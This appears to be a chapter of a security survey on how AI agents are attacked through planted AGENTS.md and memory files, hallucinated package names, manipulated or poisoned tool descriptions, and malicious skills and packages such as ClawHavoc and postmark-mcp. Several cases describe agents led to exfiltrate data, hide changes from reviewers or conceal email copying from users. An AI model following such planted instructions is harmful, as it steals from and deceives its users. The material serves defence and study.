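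Nobody knows how the file got into Downloads. Forever showed that a web page can save one there without a click, but there is no evidence that this attacker used that method. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and displayed a download notification, while Brave asked first.

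The victim also has to start an agent in Downloads. OpenAI's Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in an untrusted folder, but a single earlier session in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*).

Forever ran the attacker's file through Codex, which complied in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic notes that most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex first changed its own computer-wide settings, so the attacker's command would run again in every later Codex session, whichever folder the user opened.

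The attack on Claude Code succeeded less often, about half the time. The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which presented a settings change as routine company configuration. The change would redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. The two rates allow only a rough comparison of the agents, because the files and the actions they requested were different.

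Since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*). One planted file could now reach both agents, though Forever's tests don't show how Claude Code would respond to the attacker's original file.

It is unclear how many people are exposed. Forever says in a post that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but in the post's summary for managers it says that half of the companies measured had employees using such agents at all. Both statements can be true only if nearly every company that uses the agents also runs them in Downloads.

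Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow these files. That seems too strong, since operating systems already ask before running a program from the internet, and an agent could likewise ask before following a newly downloaded instruction file. Until agents do, David advises people never to start one in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

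Software packages can write these files too. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration in which a compromised library created an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program under development and to leave the change out of its summary for reviewers.

Attackers have also used startup files against ordinary programming tools. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that takes effect when a developer opens a project in an editor such as Visual Studio Code. Google's threat intelligence service linked the file to a group it was already tracking.

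Cisco demonstrated MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code that used both memory and startup settings. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's preferences and projects in memory files. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so the notes had much the same authority as the developer's instructions.

In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project and agreed to install its packages. One package then overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed the global settings to add the attacker's text to every prompt. The changes survived reboots. When the researchers asked where to store a secret key, the poisoned agent recommended putting it in the source code and gave no warning.

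Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives the memories less authority but doesn't stop a program from changing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the computer's user and any script running as that user fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

Anthropic has a point about the first step, since a malicious package that can rewrite memory files could do plenty of other damage. But the poisoned notes can remain after the package is gone, so a developer who deletes the project might still receive insecure advice in unrelated work.

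In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler argues that companies should govern agents' memories as they govern passwords and identities. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten for agentic applications. The two warnings aren't fully independent, because the co-lead of the OWASP entry describes MemoryTrap as "our recent Cisco research" in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

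When Claude Code finds certain settings files in a folder, it asks whether the user trusts that folder. Even so, The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. It also describes an attack that avoided the trust prompt by hiding its instructions in a README, a text file that nearly every project contains.

### Checks, filters and ways to undo the damage

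A memory system can inspect a note before saving it. Mem0 does something similar by accident, because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. It stored the planted text in 60.8% of Yang and colleagues' runs, while the other four systems stored it in about 98% or more. Tuning the text raised Mem0's figure to 77.4%. Another attack, *MemPoison* (2026), targets memory systems that save only selected content and reached success rates of up to 95%.

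Filters for harmful content do poorly against planted notes because the notes can look harmless. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that neither Llama Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, nor attempts to sanitise the memory stopped MINJA. A hospital system could plausibly contain a note that one patient's data has moved to another patient's record. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Gao and colleagues (2026) in which filters accepted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or met a later trigger.

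A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, checks related memories together when the agent is about to use them, because a bad record can look harmless alone. It compares the reasoning that each memory leads to and treats outliers as suspect. This comparison works less well if most of the related memories are bad. A-MemGuard also keeps lessons from past errors in a separate memory.

Other defences act on the passages a system has retrieved. Before the model reads them, RAGDefender, also from 2025, uses lightweight machine learning to remove those that appear to be planted. Such a filter can only choose among the passages it receives, so if nearly all of them are planted, as in PoisonedRAG, the model may be left with no genuine passage to answer from. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that defences that process each retrieved item separately and then combine the results can't recover the right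 answer when every item is poisoned.

Perplexity filters flag text that is improbable under a language model, such as strings of random characters. They work well against crude triggers. With a filter in place, triggers from an older method called GCG caused the intended harm in 4.6% of tests on the driving agent, while AgentPoison's more natural wording did so in 47.2%. When the user's request was rephrased to break up any trigger it contained, AgentPoison still succeeded in 50.0% of tests. Zou and colleagues also found perplexity checks and paraphrasing insufficient against PoisonedRAG, whose texts can read like ordinary prose.

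Graph-structured stores need different checks. They hold facts as links between entities, such as a hotel and the chain it belongs to, and answer questions by following several links in a row. Graphiti's low rates in MemoryDojo don't show that this structure is safer against false links, because Yang and colleagues planted text and let Graphiti build its own links. Jiang and colleagues point to research in which attackers insert false links into the graph. One false link can affect many questions that have no wording in common, and it may pass a filter that examines each item separately. A defence would have to verify the link itself, for example by tracing it to its source document and looking for a second source.

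Source labels would help with this and with the invoice example. Memory systems often rewrite what an agent has read as a summary or preference, and a stranger's claim about the user can then look like something the user said. If a label survived every rewrite, software could stop any note that began in an outsider's email from changing where invoices go. Merely showing the label to the model would be weaker protection, because Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag. Labels also don't help when an attacker has edited a source the system trusts.

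An expiry date limits how long a planted memory can affect an agent. In MemoryDojo's mixed runs without history, the effect faded on its own in four of the five systems. In Letta, it persisted in around 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after the attack, probably because Letta keeps its core memory permanently in the context window.

An agent that acts on a planted note may also record what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction under a later date. When the planted text was tuned, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned material, depending on the system, retrieved at least one of these later copies. Deleting only the original note would have left the copies in place.

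Rolling the whole memory back to a snapshot from before the attack also removes the copies, but it erases everything useful the agent has learned since. Someone first has to notice the attack and work out when it began. That may take a while, because in the runs with history the agents kept completing their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

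## Tricking an agent into choosing the wrong tool

The travel agent got the name of its Python library from a blog post. Without the post, it would have had to recall a suitable library from its training or pick one from a list of available tools. Outsiders can influence either choice, sometimes without a hidden instruction.

### From a request to a name

Jiang and colleagues write the choice as a mapping from the user's intent to a tool's identifier:

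f(Intent) → Tool ID

For an attack, they add a disturbance ε to the input, and the mapping returns the attacker's tool:

f(Intent + ε) → malicious Tool ID

ε sits in the tools' descriptions and other material around the request, although the notation could suggest that the user's intent has changed. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how MCP servers describe their tools, treats the chosen tool as a function of two separate inputs, the user's query and the information about the available tools. For each tool, that information consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The model doesn't see the tool's code, so it has to judge each tool by what the supplier wrote about it.

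Some systems first shortlist the tools whose descriptions most resemble the request. Jiang and colleagues call it "semantic masquerading" when an attacker words a malicious tool's description to resemble common requests, so that it outranks the legitimate tool.

An agent installing a software package may have no list to choose from, so the model writes a name from memory and the registry supplies whatever package has that name.

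### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker who learns of an invented name can register it, much as the Pandex researchers registered the missing names in companies' guidance files. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

The standard measurement of how often models name nonexistent packages comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open-source ones.

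An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if models will produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each one ten more times. 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Most names (81%) were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Nearly half were at least six single-character edits away from any real package name, so a registry that blocks near-copies of existing names would miss them.

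In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (April 2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as the commercial models in the earlier study. The comparison is loose because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages its code or task required, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements.

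All five models invented the same 104 package names, about 5% of the 2,282 that Churilov found. An attacker who registers one of these names could therefore reach users of several companies' models, although outsiders can't register at least four of them. Earlier versions of the paper gave 127 shared names and higher rates, partly because Churilov had counted some correct import statements as errors.

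Other models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, including small versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named.

Few malicious registrations are publicly known. When Churilov checked the registries in November, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered since the spring, one of them with malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests, but those cases don't show that attackers choose names because models suggest them.

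Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes another possible case. The malicious npm package unused-imports, whose name looks like a shortened version of a real package's name, still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas writes for Aikido, which sells protection against such packages, but concedes that nobody can prove what the attacker intended. People also shorten package names, so the attacker may have been counting on human mistakes rather than AI ones.

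There is better evidence that a package registered under an invented name would get downloads. In early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name huggingface-cli, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. We can't tell from that count how many downloads began with a model's suggestion. Durnas notes that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its projects, so some people may have got the command from there.

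In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered the package name react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names. The name had first appeared by mistake in a batch of 47 skills that a language model wrote, and copies of those skills spread it to 237 code repositories. After Eriksen registered it, the package got a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to other agents following the instructions in those skills.

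Agents also have to guess the names of repositories and skills. A user who asks a coding assistant to download a project from GitHub often gives only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner's account. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which an outsider controls the account or skill that the model wrongly names. Six coding assistants fetched the planted repository and acted on instructions inside it in 20% to 65% of runs. For three general assistants asked to install skills, the range was 40% to 100%.

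Each of these figures comes from 10 or 20 runs. The repository attacks also centred on one recent project, and models were less likely to know who owned it, so the rates provide little evidence about famous older projects.

Checking that a package name exists before installing it doesn't help once an attacker has registered that name. Retrieving information about real packages for the model helps somewhat, and in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* it lowered the rate of invented package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues reduced one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% with further training, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model generates them. However, any method that treats the registry as its list of valid names will accept a malicious package that is already there.

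### Descriptions written to win

When several tools could do the job, small changes to their descriptions can determine which one the model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools with the same function, and edited the description of one tool in each pair. They showed each pair in both orders because position alone had a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

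Adding one sentence to a tool's description, claiming that it was the most effective and should have priority, made both GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. A combination of edits raised this to more than 11 times. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained also increased its use by both models, while mentioning a famous company influenced GPT-4.1 but barely affected Qwen. The models had no way to check any of these claims.

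A supplier could make money by tricking agents into choosing its server. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a user who has installed several MCP servers with similar functions, one of which charges a fee or carries advertising. They tested eight kinds of server and five models, with ten queries for each server. In most settings, crude self-praise in the name or description got the server chosen every time. A subtler version, written like ordinary advertising, was still highly effective and aroused less suspicion.

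Wang and colleagues estimate that such manipulation could shift more than $200,000 a year among web search servers alone, but they don't report that anyone has earned the money.

The favoured server may do its job well, in which case the harm resembles that of a misleading advertisement. It is also hard to decide which descriptions a filter should reject. For example, Faghih and colleagues found that usage examples made both models somewhat more likely to choose a tool, but MCP's own guidance recommends including them.

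### One server's description, another server's tool

A tool's description can also carry malicious instructions. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, named this attack "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025 in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Six days later it published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

The researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp, which could read and send messages, and to a second server of their own, which offered a fact of the day. The description of the fact tool included instructions for using the WhatsApp sending tool. The next message the agent sent went to the researchers' number, along with the user's chat history.

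The attack needed only the fact tool's description, so the agent never had to call the tool. Descriptions from all connected servers enter the same context window, where text from one server can change how the model uses another's tools. Isolating the untrusted server's code would therefore not have helped.

Cursor and Claude Desktop, the two applications that Invariant Labs discusses, ask the user to confirm each tool call. The confirmation box in the demonstration showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The rest of the message was outside the visible part of the box.

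The WhatsApp case was what Jiang and colleagues call argument injection, because the agent used a genuine, permitted tool with the wrong arguments.

The researchers also leaked the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions, but this took more work. They suspect that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description, which would make descriptions an especially good place for an attacker to put instructions. They give no success rates for either attack, so the demonstration shows that both were possible in April 2025 but not how often they would have worked.

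### When an approved tool changes

The fact tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The server replaced that description with the malicious one the second time it started, and the user received no notice. Invariant Labs calls such a switch a "rug pull".

MCP allows tool definitions to change, even mid-session, and a server can notify the client when they do. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that this notice serves only to refresh the client's tool list. The protocol does not require the client to ask the user for consent again.

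Updates made without malicious intent can create a similar problem. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. The old version accepted a command and a time limit. The new version also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A safety rule written for one shell may not work in another, so the user's earlier approval now covered an option they had never considered.

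Programmers usually ask whether an update is compatible, meaning that every call the old version accepted still works:

old calls ⊆ new calls

For the user's approval to remain valid, the inclusion has to run the other way. The new version should accept no value that the old one refused, at least for arguments that affect what the tool acts on, where data goes or how code runs:

new values ⊆ old values

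Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 compatible changes to tools' inputs. Of these, 412 allowed something new, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that carried authority in this sense. They also surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asked for approval again when a tool's inputs widened, although they couldn't determine how two of them behaved.

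A client can prevent silent changes by pinning a tool's definition. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text the user approved, and compares it with the hash of the current definition. If the two differ, the client blocks the tool until the user approves the new version. The drawback is the number of approval requests. The table shows how often four possible rules would have required a new approval across the 565 updates that Ameur and colleagues examined, and which changes each rule would have caught.

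| Ask again when | Requests | Catches the WhatsApp switch | Catches the new shell option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description or inputs change | 2,004 | Yes | Yes |
| The inputs change | 1,197 | No | Yes |
| The inputs may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | No | Yes |
| Old calls stop working | 617 | No | No |

The strictest rule produces an average of about 3.5 approval requests per update. The rate is about one request every three updates for the official reference servers, but more than eight per update for popular third-party servers. A user who gets eight requests per update will probably soon approve them without reading them. The SchemaCaps rule produces about a third as many requests, but by design it does not cover changes to descriptions, so it would need a separate check to stop the WhatsApp attack. None of the four rules can detect malicious code behind an unchanged definition.

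### Permitted lists and exact names

The most direct defence is to limit the agent to a fixed list of tools and packages. If the model then invents a name, the software around it blocks the request, even if someone has registered that name. Somebody has to vet each item before it goes on the list.

With a fixed list, the agent can no longer find new tools for itself, and somebody has to keep the list up to date. The list would have stopped the travel agent from installing the blogger's library, but also from using a legitimate one that saved the company money. Spracklen and colleagues call a list of known good packages "a blunt and reactive approach", though they expect it to work better than checking whether a name exists.

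A list of permitted tool names also doesn't stop persuasive descriptions from influencing which of those tools the agent chooses, or prevent the agent from following instructions inside the descriptions. The user in the WhatsApp demonstration had approved both servers, so the list needs to pin their tool descriptions too.

Exact identifiers reduce how much the model has to infer. A user can give the full address of a GitHub project, including its owner, and a company can specify a package's publisher and version. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, since malicious packages can have high download counts. A signature can confirm the publisher's identity, but the user still has to know which publisher is the right one, and people often ask an agent to find a tool because they don't know that themselves.

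A company could instead let its agents search freely but require a person to approve anything new before installation. Durnas similarly advises treating package installation by an agent as a privileged operation. With approval required, the agent keeps some of its ability to discover tools, but its work stops until somebody answers. Unless that person investigates further, they will judge the tool by the same name and description that led the model to choose it.

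## Malicious skills, tool servers and packages

A user who approves a new tool has usually seen only its name and description. The installation may include a program that can start before the agent first uses the tool.

### What runs, and with whose permissions

A skill's scripts normally run only when the agent follows the skill's instructions to run them. A local MCP server's code runs even if the agent never calls a tool, because the host application has to launch the server before it can list its tools. An npm package can run a script during installation, and a Python package can run code when another program imports it.

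| What the user adds | When its code can run | Whose permissions it has |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | When the agent follows its instructions or runs its scripts | The agent's, which are usually the user's |
| Local MCP server | As soon as the host application starts it | The user's |
| Remote MCP server | On the supplier's computer, when an agent connects | The supplier's, plus any account access the user has granted |
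| Package | During installation, on import, or when someone runs it | Those of whoever installs or runs it |

An operating system generally gives a program the permissions of the user who started it, regardless of who wrote it. A stranger's script can therefore read the user's saved passwords and access keys, unless the agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates programs from the rest of the computer. Skills in OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, inherit access to the command line, the file system, stored credentials, the user's email and chat accounts, and a memory that lasts between sessions, according to Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools to developers.

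Malicious code may run as soon as an agent loads a script. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill for checking prediction-market odds. Its main script had more than 460 lines of working code and an innocently named function that gave an attacker control of the computer. The script called this function before it read the agent's request, so even loading the script to read its help text would have set off the attack.

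### Harm through code and harm through instructions

Malicious code damages any computer that runs it, regardless of how the model interprets it. Malicious instructions work only if a model follows them, but antivirus software may not detect them because they are written in ordinary language.

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found a weather skill whose code fetched a real forecast but also sent an outsider the file where OpenClaw users typically keep their access keys. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose attack needed no code. Its instructions made the agent send a hidden copy of messages to an outside address and not tell the user. A person reading those instructions, which were written for an agent, would probably have been suspicious.

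Many skills combine the two by using instructions to bring in code. The main example in VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) is a skill for financial data that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. Its setup section required the user to download and run malware hosted elsewhere, a step that either a person or an agent could carry out.

Code in a skill can also plant instructions. One skill, presented as a religion for AIs, came with an installer that added text to the files OpenClaw loads at every start. Deleting the skill could leave that text behind. The skill's author called it benign, but VirusTotal points out that the same method could permanently weaken an agent's safety rules.

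Snyk found malicious code patterns in all 76 skills it confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91% of them. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the problems in their malicious skills in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts. These results are compatible because a command written in an instruction file can count as code in Snyk's figures and as documentation in Liu and colleagues' figures. A scanner that opens only the scripts would miss such a command.

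### The ClawHub campaigns

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, spread quickly in early 2026. Its users get most of their skills from ClawHub, its public registry. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Attackers began publishing malicious skills within weeks. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, dates 28 of them to 27–29 January and another 386 to 31 January–2 February.

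The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub.

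The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation whose prerequisites section told the user to install a helper program first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent by the month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro separately found OpenClaw skills that delivered Atomic Stealer. The other six skills in Koi's audit used different methods, such as hiding a backdoor in working code.

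Later counts were larger, but they overlap and shouldn't be added together. On 2 February VirusTotal reported that it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and that "hundreds" had malicious characteristics. One account had published 314 of them. The skill VirusTotal examined in detail led to the same two malicious files Koi had found, so both companies were probably looking at much the same campaign.

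VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that by 5 February researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, with 677 from one account. Koi's total on 16 February was only 824. The two may have counted differently, for instance in whether they included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

By the time of Koi's update, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the registry grew faster.

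OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting signed-in users report skills. ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three separate reports. It later began screening skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, and blocked downloads of those flagged as malicious.

Some still got through. In June Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described five malicious skills that it had found unblocked on ClawHub between February and May:

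- Two skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the same fake prerequisites as ClawHavoc to install a different password stealer.
- One skill delivered Atomic Stealer from a file padded with 22 MB of filler, enough to exceed the size limits of many scanners. Another company had disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- One skill gave financial advice and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
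- One skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a token, in a scheme that let the operator buy first at the lowest price.

The last two didn't need to install malware. The financial adviser skill fetched its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time the agent used it, so the publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill. Someone who read the skill carefully before installing it would have seen where the list came from, but not what it would later contain.

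Unit 42 reported all five, and OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such skills and lists Koi's software among its products, so Unit 42 and Koi no longer have separate commercial interests in the subject.

### Confirming malice in 98,380 skills

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how many skills actually did something malicious rather than just looking suspicious. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index skills that developers have put on GitHub. They did not collect skills from ClawHub.

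They first searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading access keys or running code from the internet, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%.

Harmless skills can also match suspicious patterns, since a backup skill has to send files somewhere and a tool that tests passwords has to handle passwords. The researchers therefore ran every candidate with several inputs in an isolated container stocked with fake keys. They monitored its network traffic, file use and system calls for up to 60 seconds, and found 762 skills whose behaviour warranted a closer look.

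Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each of the 762 skills, comparing its behaviour with its documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the rest were legitimate security tools and similar programs.

The true number is almost certainly higher. Liu and colleagues inspected 413 candidates that the process had not confirmed and judged 1.9% to be attacks that the test had missed. At that rate, all the unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 missed attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the test's 60 seconds. They don't establish how many of those would have done harm, but if even a quarter would have, the total would approach a thousand. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

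The registries eventually removed all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill once researchers have reported it.

Liu and colleagues divide most of the attackers' skills into two types:

- Data Thieves download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials and send them away. There were 110 of these.
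- Agent Hijackers override the agent's instructions, for example to bypass its safety rules or stop it consulting the user. There were 16 of these.

Only 8 skills did both, and 23 did neither. The researchers compared these numbers using an odds ratio, which is 1 when two techniques are unrelated and below 1 when they tend to occur separately:

(8 × 23) / (110 × 16) ≈ 0.1

They conclude that the two types reflect different strategies and need different defences. Monitoring what code does may miss a hijacker, and filtering instructions may miss a thief.

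The practical advice is sound, but the odds ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample includes only malicious skills, so a skill without one technique was more likely to have another, which alone pushes the ratio below 1. In addition, one publisher made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) from a single template, each impersonating a different brand and assuring users that their credentials were safe. At least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from this publisher, so much of the pattern may reflect one person's or group's habits.

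Six skills fitted neither type and used the agent's own features to attack its user. One redirected requests meant for Claude to a server controlled by the attacker, who could read every prompt and document. Another was a near-perfect copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

### Why the published shares differ so much

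Estimates of the share of bad skills range from a fraction of a percent to more than a third. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports about 17% among the OpenClaw skills the company analysed in early February.

| Source | What it counted | Skills counted | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour seen in a test and confirmed by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
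| Snyk | Malicious content confirmed by a person | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | At least one suspicious pattern | 4,287 of 98,380 | 4.4% |
| Koi, first audit | Skills judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | At least one critical security issue | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Bitdefender | Malicious behaviour | Not given | About 17% |
| Snyk | Any security flaw | 1,467 of 3,984 | 36.8% |

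Much of the spread in the figures comes from mixing three categories of skill. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as an access key its author forgot to remove. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that often accompanies attacks. A confirmed malicious skill is one that an investigator has examined and found to be built for harm. Snyk's largest figure, 1,467 skills, includes careless mistakes of every severity. Snyk's headline describes these skills as "malicious payloads", although Snyk confirmed 76 as malicious in the report itself.

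Different definitions explain only part of the variation between counts. Koi and Snyk both counted malicious skills on ClawHub within days of each other, but Koi found 341 and Snyk found 76. ClawHub may have removed many of the ClawHavoc skills before Snyk's scan. Snyk also checked only hundreds of skills by hand, so it may have left some malicious ones unconfirmed.

The malicious share also depends on which registry is examined. Koi audited ClawHub during a campaign, whereas Liu and colleagues examined two much larger indexes of GitHub projects. An attacker can publish hundreds of copies of one skill, so the share partly reflects how many copies each attacker uploads. Without the publisher of the 85 templated skills, the figure from Liu and colleagues would fall from 0.16% to about 0.07%.

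Users don't pick skills at random, so these percentages don't measure a typical user's chance of installing malware. In February, Snyk's detectors raised no critical warnings about the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, another registry, but attackers later got their skills onto its list of trending downloads.

A component that is vulnerable but not malicious can still do serious damage. The German web host Mittwald offered its customers an MCP server so that their agents could manage their websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which keep a user logged in without a password, and then compromised 56 customer projects. A search for malicious suppliers would not have flagged Mittwald, because it had no harmful intent.

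### One added line

The first known malicious MCP server in real use was postmark-mcp, found in September 2025. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mailing service. Postmark had published a legitimate server on GitHub, and a developer unconnected to the company copied the code and released it on npm under the same name.

The package worked as advertised for its first 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's own address. Koi noticed the change and contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept running.

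The agent had no good way to detect this, because the message it asked the server to send went out and the server reported success. The extra recipient wasn't in the agent's request, so a confirmation prompt would have helped only if it showed the email the server actually sent. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have helped, but pinning the tool's description would not, because the description didn't have to change.

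Koi warned that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but the developer uploaded this one on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), its entry in a public database of malicious packages, dates from eleven days later. A developer can publish fifteen harmless versions in a few days, so that many versions don't necessarily show a long record of good behaviour.

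### Skills that turned malicious after they became popular

In July 2026 an attacker used the same delay on a much larger scale. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to one GitHub account that impersonated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

On 2 July the attacker copied all of Paperclip's code, including its useful skills, under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and began collecting installs while they were still clean. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions to them. That day they ranked eighth on the site's list of trending skills.

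The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The malicious command was in a separate setup document, which the agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. Because skills load their files in stages, the command was not loaded until then. Some skills did not contain the command but referred the agent to another skill that led to it.

Zenity Labs found four ways in which the campaign's code could start:

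- The agent followed the setup instructions in a skill.
- A program imported one of the attacker's Python packages, or someone ran it.
- An installation script ran while the agent was installing the copied version of Paperclip.
- Someone used certain functions of that copy after installing it.

Each route led to a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what it found to the attacker.

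The attacker also published two packages on PyPI, where security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks, until Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of the report. The same person was attacking the same kinds of user in both places, so the skills probably lasted longer because people were watching the skills registry less closely than PyPI.

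### Compromised packages and a counterfeit agent

Attackers sometimes take over genuine packages. In September 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised two packages belonging to MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents. One was a plugin for OpenClaw. Both installed programs that stole developers' credentials. Checking the publisher's name would not have exposed the attack, because the publisher was genuine.

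Another group posed as an investment programme called Apex and offered cryptocurrency start-ups an entire coding agent, with free AI credits as bait. *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent was a repackaged copy of a real one, Oh My Pi, and that 1,351 of its 1,363 files were identical to the original.

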